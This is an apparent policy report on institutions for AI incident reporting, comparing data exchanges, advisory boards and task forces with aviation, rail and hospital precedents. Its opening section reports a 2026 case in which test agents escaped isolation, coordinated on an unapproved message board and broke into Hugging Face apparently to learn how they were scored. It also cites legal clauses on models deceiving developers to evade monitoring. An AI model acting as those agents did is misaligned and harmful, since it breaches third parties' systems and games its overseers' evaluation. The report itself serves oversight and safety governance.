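# Standing task forces, advisory boards and federated data exchanges for AI safety: design options and precedents

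## Incidents, near misses and the bodies that learn from them

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, and passing the records to people who can learn from them or act on them. Nuclear power, civil aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have done the same for decades. They have also developed permanent exchanges to pool the records, expert boards to interpret them and task forces to make sure problems are fixed. For AI, most of these institutions are new or missing, and the evidence of what goes wrong is scattered among developers, the businesses that use their models, the public and governments.

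In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

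A company in Hugging Face's position can see an intruder on its servers but not the intruder's reasoning. The developer has the agents' logs, but these cover only its own side of the connection. OpenAI sent a report to European officials, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, held that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that OpenAI had to report even this one. By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these parties could tell from its own records how often other developers' agents had tried the same thing.

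*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident may turn up at a cloud provider, a partner company or an application built on someone else's model, so no single organization sees them all. Automated monitoring does not close the gap. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

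Even two companies that look for the same harm may produce records that nobody can combine. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares two such measurements. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one interaction in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of interactions, and the conditions they measure overlap only partly.

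### Three terms and three bodies

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. A *near miss* is an incident that ended without harm. A *hazard* is a condition of the system, such as a known flaw, that can lead to an incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a sequence in which a hazard that meets an outside environment becomes a "situation", which leads to either a near miss or a harm event. In the Hugging Face case, the hazard was a gap in the test's isolation. Running agents on a hacking task with that gap in place created the situation. If OpenAI had stopped the agents at the edge of its own network, the result would have been a near miss.

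Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition covers only events that led to it. Including near misses provides many more events to learn from, because they usually far outnumber injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting the near-miss data needed to calculate one.

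Three kinds of body can work on such records. A *data exchange* is the set of rules, agreements and software that organizations use to share the records and find patterns that no member could find alone. An *advisory board* is a group of experts from several disciplines who judge what a pattern means and what would help. A *standing task force* of officials, companies or both makes sure the agreed remedy is carried out.

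After the Hugging Face break-in, an exchange could have asked each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) whether its agents had also opened channels to one another during tests. A board could then have judged whether the problem was one company's faulty set-up or something that current training methods tend to produce. If training methods were the cause, a task force would have had to agree on a fix with all the developers and check that each had made it. One organization may hold two of these jobs, but an exchange needs its members' trust to see their records, and a board that also has to negotiate the remedy with the companies will find it harder to give a blunt opinion of them.

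### Two meanings of "federated"

Proposals for sharing AI incident data often call for a "federated" system, but the word has two meanings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses it for a common standard. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes that one government authority write a set of minimum requirements, which agencies and private bodies then adapt and apply. Federation in this sense concerns the rules, and a government may well end up holding the records.

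The CSET scheme is "hybrid" because it has three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents by law, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under published guidelines, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easy way to report. The argument for combining the channels is that each would miss incidents on its own. The researchers found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare, while a mandate covers only the events and companies that its drafters thought of. CSET would also add an independent agency to investigate the root causes of major incidents.

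In the other meaning of "federated", the members of an exchange keep their own records and run queries on them. Someone might ask, for instance, how often in the past quarter an agent under test reached a machine outside the test. Each company would search its own logs and return a number without sharing the logs. That suits firms that must protect trade secrets and users' private conversations, but it works only if every company records "agent", "test" and "outside" in the same way. The companies therefore still need a common standard of the kind CSET proposes, though adopting one would not by itself ensure that each company's records stay with it.

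### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The examples below come from their review.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | State laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general aim at accountability |
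| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and several federal agencies all take part in pesticide reporting |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The EU AI Act has one definition for safety and rights harms; most systems do not take both |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace appear to accept hazards as well as incidents |
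| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | By one estimate, device manufacturers under a legal duty send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration database |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA strips identities from the error reports that aviation staff send it |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Countries generally need a national system before joining the International Atomic Energy Agency's, so local bodies can filter what goes up |

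The wording of a reporting duty can matter as much as its existence. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of the breach laws in the table's first row, in which Kesari found that mandatory reporting to attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

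### Learning against accountability

A system's policy goal constrains most of its other design choices. A system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two goals call for opposite decisions on anonymity and penalties.

Suppose an engineer leaves a permission open during a test, notices that evening and closes it without anyone else knowing. A report from her would be ideal for learning, because she understands the near miss best. She is likely to send one only if her name is kept confidential and neither a regulator nor a plaintiff's lawyer can use the report against her or her employer. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court.

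An official who has to hold companies responsible needs named reports, because anonymous ones are less reliable and hard to follow up, and needs penalties, because a duty to report has little force without them. If these reports go to the same office under the same rules as reports meant for learning from incidents, engineers have good reason to keep quiet.

The industries mostly settled this by having regulators run the mandatory systems, while agencies without power to punish tend to run the voluntary ones. Another reason for this division, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may not want to solicit reports that reflect badly on its own record. They suggest that AI may also need several systems, each with one goal.

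Separate reporting systems can lead to duplicate requirements and data that are hard to combine, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have put in place at least 45 reporting requirements. A single place to send reports can ease the burden on those who report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes in reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency.

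The finding rests on nine American industries that Wei and Heim chose because they already had robust reporting. The review therefore records what designers settled on, and no one has compared the two arrangements directly. Still, the incentive behind the finding is plain enough, and anyone who wants to combine the goals needs to explain why people would report against their own interest.

The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents is meant both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

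### What the law requires

As of July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own.

The EU has two separate incident-reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. High-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses or in regulated products. An incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later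 than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could spoil the evidence.

For now this duty applies to almost nothing. Article 73 kept its start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same regulation, a company that makes both the model and the system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body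 for the Act, instead of the national authority. The AI Office then informs that authority.

The second duty concerns models and is already in force. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The chapter on these models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The AI Office gained power to enforce it a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, the obligation most likely came from this chapter.

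In California, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had argued for reporting after release on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The state's law SB 53, passed later that year, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law names four kinds of incident:

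- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, the threshold being more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

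The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting limit and a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Almost all of these duties begin only once someone has suffered harm. Gomez and colleagues identify the deception clause in SB 53, which New York now shares, as the one trigger that needs no confirmed harm. The EU definition makes a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The deception clause is also narrow, since it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Whether that exclusion covers a case like Hugging Face is open to dispute, because OpenAI was testing the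 agents, but for hacking. If OpenAI had stopped them at its own network, it would probably have had nothing to report under the EU rules either.

Harm that builds up in small amounts escapes incident rules for a different reason. Gomez and colleagues applied their own escalation procedure to ten cases, including the sexualized deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One such image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the images reach four or five only when counted together. The EU and California rules assess incidents one at a time and have no working provision for adding them up. European financial regulation requires banks to group computer failures that share a root cause and assess them together. A bank can do that from its own logs, but when the shared cause is a model that hundreds of companies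 have built into their products, someone has to compare many firms' records to see that the cause is shared.

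## Confidential error reports in aviation, rail and hospitals

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain ridge on its approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), nobody had a way to get such details to other airlines' crews.

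The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to Linda Connell, who later directed its successor, in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Safety through confidentiality*. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and proposed NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots.

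NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. In the first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The jump from nothing to nearly 500 reports a month suggests that people care a great deal about who reads their reports. But the change of reader may not explain all of the increase, because pilots also got better protection from penalties. Connell credits the FAA's deputy administrator with winning a bureaucratic fight to make that protection strong.

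### The path of a report

Suppose a controller tells an airline pilot to circle at a radio beacon, and she turns the wrong way because her chart differs from the controller's. She may have broken a rule, but she has also found a hazard to other crews.

The person reporting an event describes it on a NASA form, online or on paper. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline while they hold this job. They first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident, which the program does not protect. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the person's name still attached.

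If the hazard looks serious, the analysts send an alert, without the pilot's name, to whoever can correct it. In 2023 they sent one about a holding pattern at a beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions, and said it should have them corrected by early October. ASRS has no authority to order a correction and relies on replies like this one.

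An analyst may call the pilot to ask what she saw or why she acted as she did. The staff combine her report with any others about the same event, code it in a standard vocabulary and remove anything that could identify her. Her name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA sends the strip back to her as a receipt, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. In the public database, "ZZZ" replaces airport names. In 2018, only about 7% of reports appeared there, because analysts choose which ones to process in full.

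The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The first concerns the report itself: federal regulations bar the FAA from using it, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The second applies if the FAA learns of the wrong turn from another source, such as the controller. The agency may then find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

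- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacks the competence to fly;
- no FAA enforcement action has found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The deadline gives her a reason to report before she knows whether anyone else noticed, and the returned strip is her proof that she did. Immunity does not explain all the reports, however, since about 42% of them, according to Connell, had nothing to do with rule-breaking. According to the FAA, as of 2021 nobody had breached the promise of confidentiality since NASA took over.

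NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early years. The average in 2025 was about 11,000 a month, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). In April 2026 the system received 9,881 reports, half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 52 alerts, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In 2018 it had 28 staff, some of them part-time, and its budget had been flat since 1997.

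NASA credits the reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

More than twenty times as many reports arrive now as in the early years, but flying has not become twenty times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

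reports = flights × incidents per flight × share of incidents reported

Safety officials want to know the rate of incidents per flight, but ASRS provides only the number of reports. A hundred reports of wrong turns might mean that crews made a hundred and reported them all, or that they made a thousand and reported a tenth. To estimate the rate, an analyst also needs the number of flights at risk and the share of incidents that people report. That share is usually much harder to find, because nobody has a list of unreported incidents.

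That share can change abruptly. Air traffic controllers supplied about 1% of ASRS reports until they got their own reporting program. Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation that in 2010 and 2011 their reports jumped to about 10% of the earlier annual total. Such a jump after a new program starts is not evidence that controllers became less safe.

Reporters also choose what to send, and some may write to protect themselves. Nobody investigates whether the accounts are accurate, except in reports that lead to alerts. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data to infer distributions or trends in general, though it considers the reports very effective for spotting hazards that deserve further study.

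NASA also tried to measure incident rates with a survey. Between 2001 and 2004 it asked more than 29,000 pilots how many incidents they had seen and how much they had flown. The answers about flying supplied a denominator for the rates, and the survey did not depend on pilots deciding to file a report. But the National Research Council found so many flaws in the survey's design that it advised against using the results for rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

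Voluntary reports can identify a danger without preventing an accident. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Christie (2025), in *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, found at least 15 ASRS reports since 1991 about airplanes and helicopters flying too close together near the airport. One described a regional jet that nearly hit a helicopter in 2015 after switching from runway 1 to runway 33. The airliner in the 2025 collision had made the same switch.

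FAA tracking data showed that close encounters were far more frequent than fifteen reports in 34 years might suggest. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times, according to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigated the collision. The number of reports and the number of encounters are not directly comparable, because many of the encounters may have been routine by that airport's standards, and the public database omits most reports. Still, the pilots had correctly identified the hazard, though only the tracking data could show how often it arose.

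Neither source led the FAA to move the helicopter route in time. The NTSB's probable cause included the agency's failure to regularly review its routes and available data and to act on recommendations. The board also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged them from filing reports because the reports made their facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Staff can bypass such managers by reporting confidentially to NASA, but the FAA still has to act on the reports.

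### The railway copy

The US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, began a trial of a similar system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), in 2007 and put it into full operation in 2014. Railway workers use it to report events such as a train exceeding a temporary speed limit. NASA again receives the reports, removes identities and issues alerts. Accidents above the regulator's reporting threshold, injuries and deliberate violations do not qualify.

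In C3RS, unlike ASRS, NASA sends each de-identified report to a review team at the railroad concerned, made up of managers, labor representatives and a federal inspector. The team, which knows the track and equipment, looks for the root cause and recommends a remedy. The railroad's management decides whether to adopt it.

By August 2022, 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined the close call system, covering about 23% of eligible workers, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. None of the seven largest freight railroads had joined, although two had taken part in the trial.

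The auditors interviewed 14 railroads that had not joined the program. Ten of them, including all seven of the largest, already had internal reporting systems. Six objected to giving up the ability to discipline workers, and three of them feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five doubted that the reports would stay confidential. A small railroad pointed out that with so few employees and incidents, it would be hard to keep a reporter's identity secret, and a large one was uneasy about having a federal inspector on the review team.

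Delay was another obstacle. NASA waits at least 30 days before it sends a cleaned report to the railroad, so that managers cannot easily match it to a particular shift. It can warn a railroad sooner if an analyst sees an urgent danger, but five of the 14 railroads thought the information would arrive too late. Companies with their own systems could fix a fault within days and let workers see the result.

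Railroads that joined did not always get useful reports. One passenger railroad had received five since 2019, and one small freight line had received only one. Some reports gave no more detail than "I was speeding." NASA found that 73% of reports needed a follow-up call and only 60% of those calls succeeded, so analysts did not get the clarification they wanted on nearly three reports in ten. At one railroad, the review team spent most of its meetings arguing about whether particular workers qualified for protection.

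Even so, seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said that C3RS had told them about safety problems they would not otherwise have known of. One former participant noted that the number of close calls did not seem to be falling, but this was weak evidence of failure, since voluntary reports can rise because workers trust the system more. The regulator's 2012 evaluation of one trial site, *Derailments Decline at a C3RS Site at Midterm*, used a rate instead, measuring derailments against the number of cars moved.

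After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the large freight railroads promised to join the voluntary safety program. *Freight Railroads Don't Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds* describes a later investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, which found that only BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun even limited trials and that a federal working group meant to encourage participation had disbanded. The Federal Railroad Administration commissioned an evaluation of one large railroad's trial to improve how the trial was run, rather than to measure any effect on accidents.

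Much of the contrast with aviation arises because railway workers need their employer's consent to be protected. Any pilot can write to NASA, and the FAA alone decides whether to waive its penalties. A railway worker is protected only if her employer has signed an agreement with the regulator, and with her union if there is one, promising not to discipline her. The agreement covers the punishment she is most likely to fear, but it also lets employers keep their workers out of the scheme by refusing to sign, as most have done.

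### Hospitals and the privilege for error reports

Hospitals worry most about lawsuits, since a frank account of a surgical error could help a patient's lawyer win a large award. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects the reports and analyses of errors that a hospital sends to a patient safety organization (PSO), a body that reviews them and advises the hospital. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the federal health department, keeps the official list of PSOs.

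The law makes this material privileged, so with narrow exceptions a court cannot order its release or admit it as evidence. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or documents the hospital keeps for other purposes. A patient who sues can still use the record to show what happened, but cannot get the hospital's later analysis of why. Because the protection comes from the law, the PSO can keep details that NASA has to destroy.

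The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals for a 2019 review, *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges*. More than half of general acute-care hospitals were working with a PSO, and nearly all of those found it valuable. About 80% of participating hospitals said the feedback had helped them prevent further harm, but the review did not measure injuries. Hospitals that stayed out often considered a PSO redundant, much as the large railroads did with C3RS.

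Participation was far higher among hospitals than on the railways. The privilege is a likely reason, because it gives hospitals a protection that their internal reporting systems cannot. Insurance rules have also encouraged larger hospitals to join, so the privilege does not explain the whole difference.

Pooling the data nationally proved much harder. The agency published standard definitions and report forms, the Common Formats, so that every hospital would define a fall or a medication error the same way. PSOs were to use them to send anonymous data to a national network of databases. But both the forms and the contributions were voluntary, and many PSOs used their own formats or sent nothing. The network published its first data in 2019, fourteen years after the law passed. Like those of ASRS, its figures cannot show how often events occur, because they cover only the events that staff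 noticed and reported and that a PSO then passed on.

In an earlier study, published in 2012, the inspector general measured underreporting in hospitals by having reviewers search Medicare patients' medical records for harm, then checking whether the hospitals' own reporting systems had captured it. Staff had not reported 86% of the events, often because they had not realized that what happened counted as reportable harm. A promise of confidentiality would not have helped in those cases. PSOs depend on these internal reports, so they start with only a small part of the total.

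Courts have also disagreed about how far the privilege reaches, mainly because states require hospitals to keep or submit some incident reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a report required by state law was not privileged even though the hospital had placed it in its PSO system. Two years later the court narrowed that ruling, holding that a hospital that meets its state obligations in some other way can keep the rest of its PSO material privileged. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the federal law did not override that right.

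In 2024, a federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege in a case involving BayCare, a Florida hospital group. It held that a document need not exist solely for a patient safety organization (PSO) to qualify. A hospital's lawyer must therefore consider which court might hear a case before telling staff how freely they can write. Protection that varies by court may do little to reassure a nurse who is deciding whether to describe her own mistake.

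### Would the aviation model work for AI?

Pilots accepted ASRS because the FAA, which could suspend their licenses, agreed to waive that penalty. AI engineers have no such license, so an engineer who leaves a permission open during a test is more likely to fear her manager, a confidentiality agreement or a lawsuit against the company. A regulator's waiver would do little about any of these. She would need a promise from her employer, as in C3RS, or a legal privilege like the one for hospitals, and probably both.

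Few employees of frontier AI developers have a union to negotiate the terms of a reporting program. The pilots' union told the FAA that its first design would not work and named a recipient that pilots would trust, and rail unions sign the C3RS agreements on behalf of their members. A government could consult AI developers' employees directly, but no organization could recommend the result to its members or complain publicly if someone broke a promise.

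Competition also makes useful error reports harder to share in AI than in aviation. Airlines are rivals too, but they use the same airports and charts, so correcting a chart helps all of them and gives none an advantage. A useful account of an AI near miss may reveal how a company trained its model or what an unreleased model can do. The developer would want those details removed, but another developer may need them to recognize the same hazard.

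Removing the company's name may not hide its identity, either. "Airport ZZZ" works because there are hundreds of airports and many thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that a thousand test agents had set up their own message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news, and perhaps the team to its manager. The small railroad's objection fully applies here. An intermediary could hold such reports until it had similar ones from several companies and then publish a combined account. But when agents can break into another company's servers during a test, even the 30 days that NASA waits for C3RS may be too long.

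AI is also used in many industries. ASRS can rely on a small staff of aviation experts because every report is about flying. Analysts of AI reports would need to understand medicine when a nurse reports that hospital software recommended the wrong dose, and banking when a bank employee reports that an AI agent moved money to the wrong account. Some agencies have divided this kind of work among several systems. Wei and Heim found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of employees. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

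Overlap between such channels can be useful. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that FAA reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all the reports and add information to another 7% that others have already sent. For AI, a hospital and a developer might each have part of the explanation for the same failure, but someone would have to match their reports to combine them.

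These difficulties are greatest for a scheme that companies have to join. An individual engineer could still write to an independent body, just as a pilot can write to NASA without her airline's approval. This is the best argument for copying ASRS in particular, and the record of C3RS strengthens it, because the need for each employer's consent kept most of the rail industry out. Individual reports would also bring in near misses that a company's management had never heard about or had chosen to ignore.

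Existing whistleblower laws would not be enough on their own. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended whistleblower protection for AI, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who warn of catastrophic dangers. But whistleblowing usually means accusing someone of serious wrongdoing. An engineer who left a permission open for an afternoon would be reporting her own mistake, which probably falls far below the legal threshold. She needs a law that lets her describe company systems to the reporting body despite her confidentiality agreement, forbids her employer from retaliating, and keeps the report out of court.

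Congress or a state legislature would also have to decide what happens when a near miss becomes an incident the company must report by law. The Kentucky and Florida rulings suggest that a document used for both confidential and mandatory reporting may lose its protection. It is safer to keep the engineer's account separate from the company's mandatory report from the start, while leaving the underlying logs open to investigators, as medical charts are.

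Even a well-protected channel might receive few reports at first, and their number would be a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. Developers have an advantage over the hospitals and over aviation in 1976, because their computers record how many tests an agent has run and how many conversations a model has had. They therefore know how many occasions for failure there were, but they lack a consistent count of the failures. Airlines get theirs by pooling data from flight recorders, which register a dangerous descent whether or not the pilot reports it. An AI developer could similarly search its logs for failures, using the engineers' reports to learn what to search for.

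## The US airline safety team and its pooled flight data

US airlines pool flight recordings and pilots' reports in an exchange called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to look for hazards that have not yet caused a crash. ASIAS grew out of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a task force that began by studying crashes. In CAST, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies agree on safety measures and carry them out.

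### How the team chooses what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2007).

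The members in 2007 included the FAA, NASA, the Defense Department, Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Government and industry each supply one chair. Every member sends a senior official who can commit their organization to specific actions. Membership is voluntary and decisions need consensus, but once the members agree, they expect one another to follow through. Discussions are confidential, and nobody may share another member's data without that member's consent.

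CAST started with the accidents that killed the most people. Its analysts listed the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft in US airline service from 1987 to 1996 and assigned each to one type. They picked three types to work on first: loss of control in flight, accidents during approach and landing, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA Flight 514.

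One group of specialists studied controlled flight into terrain by writing out the sequence of events in each of ten well-documented accident reports from several countries. They noted what people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the original investigators had not mentioned. They then listed 106 possible remedies and scored how effective each would be.

A second group assessed whether the remedies were practical. It considered whether the technology existed, whether someone could pay for it, and whether it would work in daily operations and be ready in time. It also considered whether a remedy would need lengthy rule-making and whether the public would accept it. This work produced eight projects, each with a plan that specified the actions, who would take them, the deadlines and the cost.

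Projects on different accident types compete for the same money, so CAST set up a permanent group of analysts to rank them. These analysts weight each past accident by its severity and estimate how much of its risk a project could remove. They also track how far the members have carried the project out. In simplified form:

risk removed = severity of the accident × chance that the measure would have prevented it × share of the industry that has adopted it

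If a measure would have prevented half of such accidents and half the industry has adopted it, it therefore counts as removing a quarter of the risk. Because adoption matters as much as effectiveness in this calculation, the team has a reason to keep checking on measures after approving them.

By 2008 the specialists had identified more than 450 contributing problems and proposed more than 900 remedies, according to a presentation by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The resulting plan contained 70 measures, 47 of which were complete. Matthews put the cost of the plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. CAST left out proposals that would have cost much more and added little safety.

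The method depends on thorough investigations of past accidents. An AI task force could copy the scoring and tracking, but it would first need several organizations' detailed accounts of the same kind of failure, similar to those ten reports.

### The 83 percent fall in fatality risk

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains how CAST calculates this risk:

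fatality risk = sum, over all accidents, of (deaths on board ÷ people on board) ÷ number of flights

In "full airplane equivalents", a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft. The team's list for 1987 to 2000 contained 77 accidents, which added up to 43.9 equivalents in about 118 million departures. A passenger on a random flight thus had about a one in 2.7 million chance of dying. Loss of control in flight contributed 26.4 of the 43.9 and controlled flight into terrain another 8.5, together about four-fifths of the total, so CAST's first choices covered at least that share of the risk.

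The measure excludes injuries. Three turbulence accidents contributed only 0.03 to it, although turbulence caused the largest share of serious injuries on airliners. CAST still created a separate team for turbulence.

Two similar percentages measure other things. CAST's presentation reported that the rate of fatal accidents fell 82% between 1996 and 2007. That rate counts a crash with one death the same as a crash with no survivors. Matthews's article gave a 73% reduction in risk by 2007. This is an estimate of what the plan achieved, based on the team's own scoring of its measures, so it depends on how accurately the specialists judged the measures' effectiveness.

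MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* quotes the manager of its ASIAS work as crediting CAST with the whole 83%. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". These causes are hard to separate. For example, CAST's completed measures include terrain-warning systems, which also help make new aircraft safer. There was also no comparison group, because all US airlines flew in the same improving system.

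The starting date may also make the result look better than it was. CAST plots its rates as five-year averages, and if the 1998 figure is one of these, it includes most of the crashes that led to the team's creation. Some improvement was likely after such a bad run, even without the team.

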